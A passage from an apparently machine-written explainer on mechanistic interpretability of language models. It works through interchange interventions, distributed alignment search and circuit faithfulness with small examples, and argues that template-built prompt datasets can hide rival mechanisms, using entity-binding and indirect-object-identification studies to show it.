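# Testing a Language Model Mechanism on a Dataset Its Discoverers Did Not Build

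## Causal models, interventions and the prompts they are tested on

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal computation. In language models, the behaviour studied is usually small and repeatable, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. Researchers propose a short algorithm for the behaviour, alter the network's internal state while it processes a prompt, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In most of these studies, the people who propose the algorithm also write the prompts, so an explanation may pass every test only because the prompts share some regularity. One remedy is to repeat the test on an outside dataset, which covers the same behaviour but was built independently of the algorithm and the original prompts.

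### Three causal models for one answer

A language model given the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" will normally answer "Ann". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses prompts like this to study how a network connects entities in a text and later retrieves one when given another.

A causal model, in this literature, is a small algorithm with named variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the variables that feed into it. Here the input is the prompt, the output is a name, and a single intermediate variable is of interest. In a positional account, that variable holds the number of the clause that contains the queried food (here 2), and the output rule returns the person in that clause. In a lexical account, the variable holds the queried word itself, "pie", and the output rule finds the clause that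 contains it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add a reflexive account, in which the variable holds a direct pointer to the answer, "Ann", and the output rule returns that name if it occurs in the prompt.

All three causal models give the right name on every well-formed prompt of this type, so counting the network's correct answers cannot tell them apart. Researchers have to change something inside the network instead.

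### An interchange intervention by hand

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. An alignment assigns each variable of the causal model to a layer and token position, and sometimes to only part of the vector there. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the information used for retrieval gathers at the last token of the prompt in layers 16 to 18. An alignment for the positional model could put the clause number there.

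The test of an alignment is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. It needs two prompts. The original input is the prompt whose run the researcher alters, and the counterfactual input is the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. (Some papers call them "base" and "source".) Take these two:

- original input: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"
- counterfactual input: "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves tea?"

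In the causal model, the clause number for the counterfactual input is 1, because tea is in the first clause. If we run the causal model on the original input but force the clause number to 1, the output rule returns Pete, the person in the first clause of the original.

The experimenter then makes the corresponding intervention on the network. She runs it on the counterfactual input and saves the activation vector at the last token in the chosen layer. She then runs it on the original input, replaces the vector at the same place with the saved one, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the network now outputs "Pete", the result matches the positional model's prediction. "Pete" is the correct answer to neither prompt, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. An output of "Tim" would suggest that the copied vector already contained the final answer, and an unchanged "Ann"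 would suggest that the vector did not affect the answer, at least at that layer. The lexical model makes no usable prediction here, since "tea" does not occur in the original input.

A better pair of prompts would give each candidate model a different answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed such pairs. In one, the original prompt matches Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The counterfactual prompt matches Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. After the intervention, the positional model predicts "jam" (from the second clause of the original), the lexical model "ale" (what Ann has in the original) and the reflexive model "pie" (the counterfactual answer). Without the intervention, the answer is "tea".

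The method also applies to variables that never appear in an output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, with a causal model of addition that has a carry-the-one variable. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If one copies the carry value from the second sum into the first, the causal model outputs 32 instead of 42. A network that stores its carry at the aligned location should make the same mistake when one copies the activations there from the second sum into the first.

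### Scoring many pairs

Because a single pair is weak evidence, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the altered network gives the output that the altered causal model predicts. The five pairs below are invented, and the hypothesis is the positional model. Each prompt is shortened, with the queried food after the dash.

| Original input | Counterfactual input | Unaltered answer | Positional prediction | Altered network | Match |
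|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete jam, Ann pie – pie? | Tim tea, Joe ale – tea? | Ann | Pete | Pete | yes |
| Pete jam, Ann pie – jam? | Tim tea, Joe ale – ale? | Pete | Ann | Ann | yes |
| Joe ale, Tim tea – tea? | Ann pie, Pete jam – pie? | Tim | Joe | Joe | yes |
| Tim tea, Pete jam – tea? | Joe ale, Ann pie – pie? | Tim | Pete | Tim | no |
| Ann pie, Joe ale – ale? | Pete jam, Tim tea – tea? | Joe | Joe | Joe | yes |

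Four of the five outputs match, so IIA is 4/5, or 0.8. But the last row is somewhat suspect because both prompts query the second clause. The intervention replaces a 2 with a 2, so the prediction would come true even if the network didn't use the copied vector. Without that row, the score is 3/4. The score therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the network, and Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of counterfactual inputs can leave out crucial settings.

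IIA for one variable also bears only on whether the chosen activations play the role of the clause number. It does not show how the network arrived at that number or whether the rest of the causal model is right, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations.

### Subspaces fitted to data

An activation vector usually carries several pieces of information at once, and copying all of it moves all of them. Researchers therefore often replace only the part of the vector that lies in a subspace, a set of directions that they claim carries one variable. Write h for an activation vector, P for the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The replacement is

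h_new = P h_counterfactual + (I − P) h_original

The first term is the counterfactual run's component inside the subspace, and the second is the original run's component outside it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula with QᵀQ in place of P, where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

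A toy network from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why the choice of directions matters. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. An original input of (0, 1) gives the hidden vector (−0.34, 0.94), and a counterfactual input of (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first input's value from the counterfactual into the original makes both inputs true, so the causal model predicts "true".

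If the first input is aligned with the first hidden unit, copying h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, so the prediction fails. But the first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which mixes the two units. Projecting onto that direction gives a component of (0.94, 0.34) from the counterfactual run, which is added to the remainder from the original run, (−0.34, 0.94). The sum is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, so the prediction holds. The first test failed because its alignment missed a variable that the network does contain.

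Researchers can't read the direction off the weights of a network of realistic size, so they fit it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, starts from a random rotation of the vector space. The causal model supplies the expected output for each pair of inputs, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the altered network produce those outputs as often as possible. The network and the causal model both stay frozen. A learned mask uses a fixed set of directions, such as individual neurons or principal components, and training selects which of them to swap.

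Unlike a plain interchange intervention, DAS fits its subspace to training pairs, and the accuracies that Geiger and colleagues reported for their learned alignments are accuracies on training data. As a check, they applied DAS to randomly initialised networks that performed the task at chance. It could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was so much random structure to search through. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that, for facts the language model GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, patching along directions found by DAS very often changed the recalled fact, while replacing the output of the entire layer component that contained those directions had no such effect. If the component carried the fact, one would expect replacing its whole output to have at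 least as much effect as patching part of it. A fitted subspace with a high IIA therefore seems to need more outside checking than a whole-vector replacement with the same score.

### Circuits, faithfulness and indirect object identification

Some explanations start from the network's parts instead of from an algorithm's variables. One can draw a network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads (units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones), and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph that, on the researchers' claim, carries out the task. To test the claim they ablate everything else, which means overwriting those components' activations with values that lack the information the task needs: zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from a counterfactual input. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything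 else ablated, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, and Mueller and colleagues both define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

G is the full network, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. The function m measures performance, commonly as the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the answer that would be correct on the counterfactual input. If m(G) is 4, m(C) is 2 and m(empty) is −4, faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. Here m(empty) is negative because a network filled with counterfactual activations gives the counterfactual answer a higher score. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than the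 empty one. The score can also fall below 0, or exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full network. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally look for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score, often 0.8.

The most studied circuit is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described for indirect object identification (IOI). The standard prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The network was GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues ascribed to it an algorithm of three steps:

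1. find the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John);
2. discard any name that occurs more than once (John);
3. output the name that is left (Mary).

They traced this to 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which match the steps. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to reduce the next class's attention to both occurrences of "John". Name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to into the output. They measured faithfulness more simply in this study, as the difference between the average logit differences of the network and the circuit. The network scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the network's performance.

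### Why researchers write their own prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots that a program fills with names, places and objects from word lists. Nearly all the work described so far uses such data, more because of the method than for convenience.

Interventions need matched pairs of prompts, in which the counterfactual differs from the original in one chosen respect and in nothing else that matters. A single substitution in a template produces such a pair. Interventions also need known correct answers, both for the two prompts and for the altered run. The causal model can supply the expected output of the altered run only if the value of each variable in each prompt is known. The program that fills a template's slots has a record of these values, but ordinary text comes without one.

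Token positions also have to line up. Overwriting the vector at the tenth token makes sense only if the tenth token plays the same part in both prompts, and a name that splits into two tokens shifts everything after it. Wang and colleagues therefore chose single-token names. When they ablated a component by replacing its activation with an average, they averaged over sentences from the same template, because the grammatical role of a given position varies between templates.

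Finally, the network has to answer correctly, because a mechanism for correct answers can't be observed in wrong ones. For the tests of causal variables in their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues discarded every example on which the network gave a wrong answer to the original input or to any counterfactual. GPT-2 small usually succeeds at IOI, but its accuracy depends on the prompts and the scoring. It gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but this figure compares only the two names. When it had to generate an answer to Mueller and colleagues' own IOI prompts, it was right 92 per cent of the time, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives 79.7 per cent.

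Behavioural benchmarks, which are built to measure how often a model is right, rarely meet these needs. For *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote new stories about characters' beliefs, partly because existing datasets lacked counterfactual pairs.

There are good reasons for this practice, but it means that the researchers' prompts determine much of what the explanation is about. Rai and colleagues point out that a task in this literature has no formal specification apart from the dataset that represents it. Mueller and colleagues go further and hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. On their view, if that input replaces a name with a random one, the network's task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from simply producing the indirect object. Huang and colleagues treat whatever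 the template holds constant as "background conditions". In the running example, these include two clauses of identical form, a different food for each person and a question at the end. In IOI, they include one name occurring twice and the other once, without which the three-step algorithm may have no name left to output. A causal model or circuit can score highly while such conditions hold, but the score alone doesn't show which of them it depends on, so it is unclear what a high score lets us conclude about other prompts.

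## How a dataset's assumptions enter the mechanism found on it

A high IIA counts in favour of a causal model only against rivals that would have scored lower on the same pairs. Some rivals could not have scored lower, and the argument for this has three premises:

1. Two different causal models can give the same output on every prompt in a dataset, and again after every interchange intervention that its pairs allow.
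2. IIA depends only on how often the altered network's output matches the causal model's prediction on those pairs.
3. A program that fills templates holds the same properties constant in every prompt it generates.

If two causal models agree in this way and place their variable at the same point in the network, they have the same IIA whatever the network does. More prompts from the same program, including held-out ones, will not distinguish the models, because the program never varies the property that would separate them. A larger sample only makes the estimate of their shared IIA more precise.

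*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the point more generally by treating IIA as a score over a chosen set of interventions. If interventions are added and some explanation still fits them all perfectly, the group of explanations that tie for best can shrink but not grow, and more than one may remain. In small trained networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many different circuits that reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. A more varied dataset can therefore eliminate particular rivals, but it can't show that none remain.

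### Counting from the start or from the end

A network might answer "Who loves pie?" by storing how far the queried clause is from the end of a list of clauses. A researcher might propose a causal model in which the stored number is the distance from the start.

Let the original prompt have n clauses and the counterfactual n′. The counterfactual's question is about clause p from the start, which is clause n′ + 1 − p from the end. After the intervention, the researcher's model predicts the person in clause p of the original. The network counts from the end, so it selects clause p + (n − n′) of the original. These are the same clause exactly when n = n′.

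In the counterfactual "Sue loves figs, Max loves nuts, Eve loves rice. Who loves nuts?", Max's clause is second from both the start and the end. If the original lists Pete, Ann and Tim, the second clause is Ann's from either end. If the original also has Joe in a fourth clause, the second clause from the start is still Ann's, but the second from the end is Tim's.

Assume that the network carries out its method without error and that every predicted clause exists. The scores are then as follows.

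| Test set | Counting from the start (wrong) | Counting from the end (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, equal lengths | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 pairs, equal lengths | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 pairs, 400 of them unequal | 60% | 100% |
| The 400 unequal pairs alone | 0% | 100% |

Even if a generator produced lists of every length from two to twenty, the two models would still tie if the prompts within each pair had equal lengths. Matching lengths keeps token positions aligned, but the intervention here is at the last token, which every prompt has, so the prompts in a pair can differ in length.

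The average can also hide the failure. If only one pair in a hundred had unequal lengths, the wrong model would score 99 per cent, which most readers would consider a success. The score on the pairs where the two models disagree is much more informative.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a related result for learning a causal model from observations alone. They consider the two models that disagree most often about interventions, among all those that fit the data perfectly. Any learning method has an expected error rate of at least half that disagreement for some possible true model. If the two models disagree about combinations of values that the data source never produces, this bound stays above zero however large the sample. Interpretability researchers also intervene, so the theorem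 doesn't apply to them directly. But an interchange intervention can only insert values that some counterfactual prompt produces, so a restricted set of prompt pairs leaves a similar gap in the combinations tested.

### A property that never varies: the number of clauses

A real case is the retrieval of names and foods, where the prevailing view was that language models find "Ann" by position. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the strongest evidence for this view came from studies that used prompts with only two or three clauses (which they call entity groups), including the short belief stories of the CausalToM dataset. Those studies also asked only about the last entity in a group. Two other studies used seven groups and also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

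With two groups, each group is either first or last, so none is in the middle. A single pair with only two groups also cannot separate all the accounts. The positional, lexical and reflexive models make three predictions, and the unaltered answer is a fourth possibility, so at least four groups are needed for all of them to differ. This is why their pair about ale, jam, pie and tea has four clauses.

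Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 groups and let each model's prediction fall on any group. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the answer depended almost entirely on position when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour. The effect of position in the middle declined as they lengthened the lists from 3 to 20 groups. The pattern held across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks.

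The lexical or the reflexive mechanism takes over where position is weak, depending on the question. In language models of this kind, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so in "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can carry information about Tim. To answer "What does Tim love?", the network can search for the token that carries "Tim" and find "tea", which is lexical retrieval. This does not work for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" came too early to carry anything about tea. The network instead picks up a pointer to "Tim" at a later token and follows it back, which is reflexive retrieval. In groups of three entities, such as a performer, a genre and an instrument, the reflexive mechanism was prominent when the answer was the first entity and the lexical one when it was the last. A study in which the answer is always the last entity is therefore unlikely to reveal the reflexive mechanism.

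Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but fell close to the group that position indicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built a combined causal model in which the positional signal spreads over neighbouring groups. If p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, group i receives the score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

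N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, the researchers ran 150 interventions and averaged the network's probabilities over the 20 groups. They fitted the model's weights and σ on 70 per cent of the combinations and divided the rest between validation and testing.

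The combined model reached an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's distributions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper's abstract reports this as "95% agreement", but it is an average similarity, not a share of prompts. A model that put all its probability on the positional group scored 0.44, below the 0.5 of a uniform guess. That score somewhat understates how well position alone can match the network, since much of the loss comes from forcing the signal onto one group. When the signal could spread across groups, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which entity the question asked for. The other two mechanisms scored 0.67 or 0.68 without position, so the combined model needs all three.

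The test combinations came from the same template as the training ones, so the 0.95 is weak evidence about other text. To test longer text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences without entities, such as "this is a known fact", and placed up to 500 tokens of them between neighbouring groups. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same as the text grew to about ten times its original length, but the lexical effect weakened with more filler. At 10,000 tokens of padding, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Twelve alternative phrasings of the clauses left the pattern unchanged. These results are encouraging, but the entities still sat in short clauses that the researchers had written, and the filler deliberately contained no competing entities. In every pair of prompts the paper prints, both prompts also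 have the same number of groups, so "position" in those pairs could mean a count from either end.

The earlier evidence for position still holds for short lists, but the conclusion did not extend to longer ones, and nobody could have predicted from the short prompts alone whether it would. Some mechanisms survive such changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement. Copying its activations from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number produced 83 per cent of the shift in verb preference that switching the whole sentence did, and the figure was the same when an adjective was added to the subject. The circuit also carried over to other templates and to naturalistic sentences, except when an extra adverb came before the verb. By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds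 two groups of agreement templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small hardly overlap. Checking whether a mechanism depends on a property that the dataset held constant therefore requires changing that property, both between pairs and within them, and repeating the intervention.

### Variables that always move together

Even if a property varies widely in a dataset, it may not help separate two hypotheses if another property varies with it. Khanzadeh and colleagues built an example from images of three handwritten digits. One digit acts as a pointer, selecting the left digit if the pointer is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, higher digits were reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network could tell them apart by either shape or colour.

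Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the experimenters edited a single digit, by recolouring it or swapping it for one of the other size, the networks broke the shape rule on 26 per cent of the edits, because they had learned to use colour. Giving one digit in ten a random hue introduced mismatches into the training data and reduced this error to 3 per cent. Adding more images of the original kind did not help.

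In the same study, Khanzadeh and colleagues used a causal model with one internal variable per digit and assumed that each variable depends on shape. For networks that relied on colour instead, the model made wrong predictions on 32 per cent of the image edits tested, although those networks classified the unedited images perfectly.

Pairs of this sort are harder to see in language prompts. Lists with more groups are also longer, so length might have caused the positional mechanism's decline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those without padding, which suggests that the number of groups is the main cause.

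Their own pairs had a second confound, which they acknowledged. The reflexive model predicts that the network will output the counterfactual answer, but so does the hypothesis that the copied vector already contains that answer. They therefore made new pairs whose counterfactual answer, "cod", does not occur in the original prompt. The network should still output "cod" if the vector contains the answer, but not if it contains a pointer, because the prompt has no "cod" to point to. At the layer they had been testing, the network did not answer "cod". One layer later it did, so it was evidently able to name a food absent from the prompt. The earlier vector therefore seems to have held a pointer.

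Tabulating each property of the prompts against each of the others can reveal such confounds. If a cell is empty, such as the one for long texts with few groups, the dataset can't be used to distinguish two explanations that differ only on that combination. A table of prompt properties won't reveal subtler confounds, such as the one between the pointer and the answer. Finding those requires writing out what each hypothesis predicts.

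### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

The usual filter for correct answers also removes the cases in which other influences win.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that circuits can match a network's correct answers while failing to reproduce most of its errors. They had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in 100,000 IOI prompts, and it chose wrongly on 884. They then compared its choices with those of several circuits, setting everything outside each circuit to average values. The circuits agreed with the network on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this test but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the errors.

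Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that the 26-head circuit had left out. They tested their selection on a fresh set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors. Restoring the selected heads at 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41.3 per cent agreement on errors, so the circuit's larger size alone doesn't explain the gain.

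Some of the restored heads take information from the object of the sentence. In "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads took from "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack". Such substitutions corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object sometimes helps determine which name the network gives, although the three-step algorithm for IOI has no variable for it and in the templates it only fills a slot.

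The study does not isolate the effect of filtering, because its discovery sets contained some prompts the model got wrong (135 of 13,000 for IOI). The rarity of these errors also does not fully explain why circuits tend to reproduce correct answers better than wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the Gemma model got 38.4 per cent of the discovery prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of its correct choices and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, several gaps on the science questions narrowed, though a gap remained for every IOI circuit. On a Python documentation task, one circuit matched errors slightly better than correct answers. A circuit that scores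 well on correct prompts may not account for the errors, so the sensible check is to keep the errors, score them separately and require the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model.

### Counterfactuals chosen to suit the hypothesis

Researchers naturally make the two prompts of a pair differ in whatever their causal model has a variable for. The danger is that rival mechanisms may then play no part in the model's behavior on that pair.

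Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this by altering the counterfactual prompt slightly, so that the name or food to which the lexical or reflexive mechanism would point did not occur in the original. The network then relied on position alone, and its answers were scattered around the indicated group. A pair like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale" has the same problem, since the two prompts share no names or foods. Such a pair can show that position influences the answer. But someone who used only such pairs might well conclude that position is the entire mechanism, because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms have nothing in the original prompt to point to.

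The remedy is to write down the rival causal models before generating the pairs, compute each model's prediction for every pair, and make sure that enough pairs distinguish the models. This doesn't cover a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested that case in image networks, where every candidate causal model relied on an internal unit that the network bypassed. The candidates all predicted the same effect from intervening on the unit, so a procedure that ran only the interventions on which they disagreed never checked that effect. In 97 per cent of runs at their widest setting, the procedure certified an explanation that was wrong about the unit. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false certifications, so it seems wise to reserve part of the test for pairs chosen independently of the hypotheses.

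### Subspaces, averages and readings taken from the same prompts

Even if the test prompts are varied, the explanation may contain quantities that the researcher computed from a narrower set. An old and simple example is naming a neuron after the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were historical statements that began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

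Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in the activation space produced apparent meanings about as readily as neurons did. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations, so each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and the "top" sentences for any direction are those in that region that lie furthest along it. The annotators knew which dataset they were looking at, and the method is correlational, so the study provides little evidence about interventions. Its advice to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies to them.

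In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to close brackets in artificial strings with 20 bracket types. From 1,000 training strings they computed the main directions of the vectors that control attention in the second layer, then discarded everything outside those directions. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the full one on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns the full network remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the full network could do.

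They found a similar gap in networks trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest for predictions that require exact copying or matching. For repeated words, simplifying one attention head left 75 per cent of predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61 per cent in an unseen language. But they found no visible gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training.

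Fitting to data causes only part of the problem. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that uses no data, in which the second layer attends only to its highest-scoring token. It was faithful on every test except strings with deeper nesting than the network had seen, where it did slightly better than the network. These were small networks built for the experiment, so the size of the gaps may differ in large language models, but DAS and learned masks also select directions by their performance on a sample of prompts.

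The averages used for ablation raise the same difficulty in circuits. An average over prompts from one template loses what differs between them, such as the names, but keeps what they share. The ablated components may therefore still supply the shared information, so the circuit can appear to perform a task that it could not perform without them. Zhang and colleagues changed the replacement values for the 26-head IOI circuit without changing the heads. Its faithfulness was 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with activations from prompts that contained three different names, while its agreement with the network's errors rose from 15.2 to 40.6 per cent. One can check for this problem by applying a fitted subspace or a stored average, unchanged, to prompts with a different constant, then recomputing it on those prompts and comparing the results.

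### Auditing a dataset

An audit can find only the regularities that someone thinks to look for, which is a large part of the case for data that other people built. It is still cheap, and it shows what an outside dataset would need to vary. The reporting scheme in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to name the behaviour, the inputs, the interventions and the explanations still unresolved. For a set of matched prompts, that comes down to the following:

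- List the number of items, their order, the length, the vocabulary, the phrasing and the place of the question. Mark every property that takes a single value.
- For each property that varies, check whether it ever differs between the original and the counterfactual input of one pair.
- Tabulate the varying properties against each other and note the empty cells.
- Write at least one rival causal model for each constant property and each empty cell. Count the pairs on which its prediction differs from that of the favoured model, and report IIA on those pairs separately.
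- Include some pairs drawn at random, without regard to any hypothesis.
- State how many prompts the filter for correct answers removed, and run the test on them too.
- Record which prompts supplied each subspace, mask and ablation average.

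## What held-out prompts, other models and the researchers' own variants can show

Before looking for somebody else's dataset, researchers can run several easier tests with their own prompts. The table ranks these tests by which of the dataset's assumptions each can expose, starting with two that expose none.

| Test | What changes | What a failure can reveal | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
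| Held-out prompts from the same generator | the sample | a subspace or circuit fitted to accidents of the sample | everything that the generator holds constant |
| The same prompts on another model | the network | a mechanism peculiar to one network | the whole dataset |
| New words in the old templates | names, places, objects | dependence on particular words | sentence structure, order, place of the question |
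| New templates | wording, sometimes order | dependence on a phrasing | whatever all the templates share |
| Variants aimed at a stated assumption | a condition that the explanation needs | dependence on that condition | every condition that nobody stated |

### Held-out prompts

A held-out split tests whether an explanation overfits its training sample. This matters for subspaces fitted with DAS and for circuits, which automatic methods assemble from noisy scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* distinguishes resampling variance, the change in a circuit when one draws fresh prompts from the same distribution, from rephrasing variance, the change when one rewords the prompts. To measure resampling variance, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of roughly 10,000, ran circuit discovery on each and compared the selected edges. When they scored edges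 in a more principled way, the four circuits overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, but circuits from different templates still differed.

An explanation can also pass on held-out prompts for reasons largely unrelated to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. Each circuit contained the top tenth of the network's components, and they kept the components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. With a common gradient-based method, these recurring components covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each prompt's circuit. But when Li and Subramani set them to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. The circuits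 shared most of their MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, and the network seems to need these for almost anything. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their task, but the recurring neurons covered a median of only 3.9 per cent of each prompt's circuit.

Anyone who reports that a circuit holds up on new prompts should therefore run another task's circuit on the same prompts as a control.

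### The same prompts on another model

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) re-examines several known circuits in Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from training. In one task, Greater-Than, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a valid year. The 200 prompts came from the generator written for the original Greater-Than study of GPT-2. The replication therefore supports a claim about more networks, but it doesn't test other ways of asking for a later year.

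If rival causal models make the same predictions on a dataset, testing more networks on that dataset cannot distinguish between them. For example, ten successful replications on lists of equal length would show that ten networks behave alike on such lists, but not whether any of them counts clauses from the start or from the end.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examines generalisation across models in detail, which helps to distinguish it from generalisation across inputs. He defines a model instance as an architecture with particular initial parameters, trained on a particular dataset, and asks what justifies extending a mechanistic claim from one instance to another. He argues that two instances may correspond in a mechanism's function, the stage of training at which it develops, its position in the network, its relations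 to other components, or the region of weight space it occupies. He mentions particular prompts as a further axis of variation in a footnote, but does not develop the idea.

In his own case study, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine random seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens), but not reliably in the same layers. He took the test sentences from ten English stories instead of templates, and the heads behaved much the same from story to story. However, attending to the previous token is one of the simplest mechanisms, and Trott acknowledges that he measured attention patterns without testing what the heads contribute to the output.

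In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a paper that finds two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of a small model and identifies them by number. The claim can't be applied to another model as worded, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Token positions cause a similar problem when generalising over inputs, so the claim has to refer to a token's role instead of its position. A mechanism therefore has two scopes, models and inputs, and evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

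### New words and new templates

Putting new words into an old template tests slightly more than a held-out split does. In one version of IOI, Rai and colleagues replaced the first names with "Person X" and "Person Y". This can expose a circuit that works only for first names, but the order of the clauses doesn't change and one name still occurs twice.

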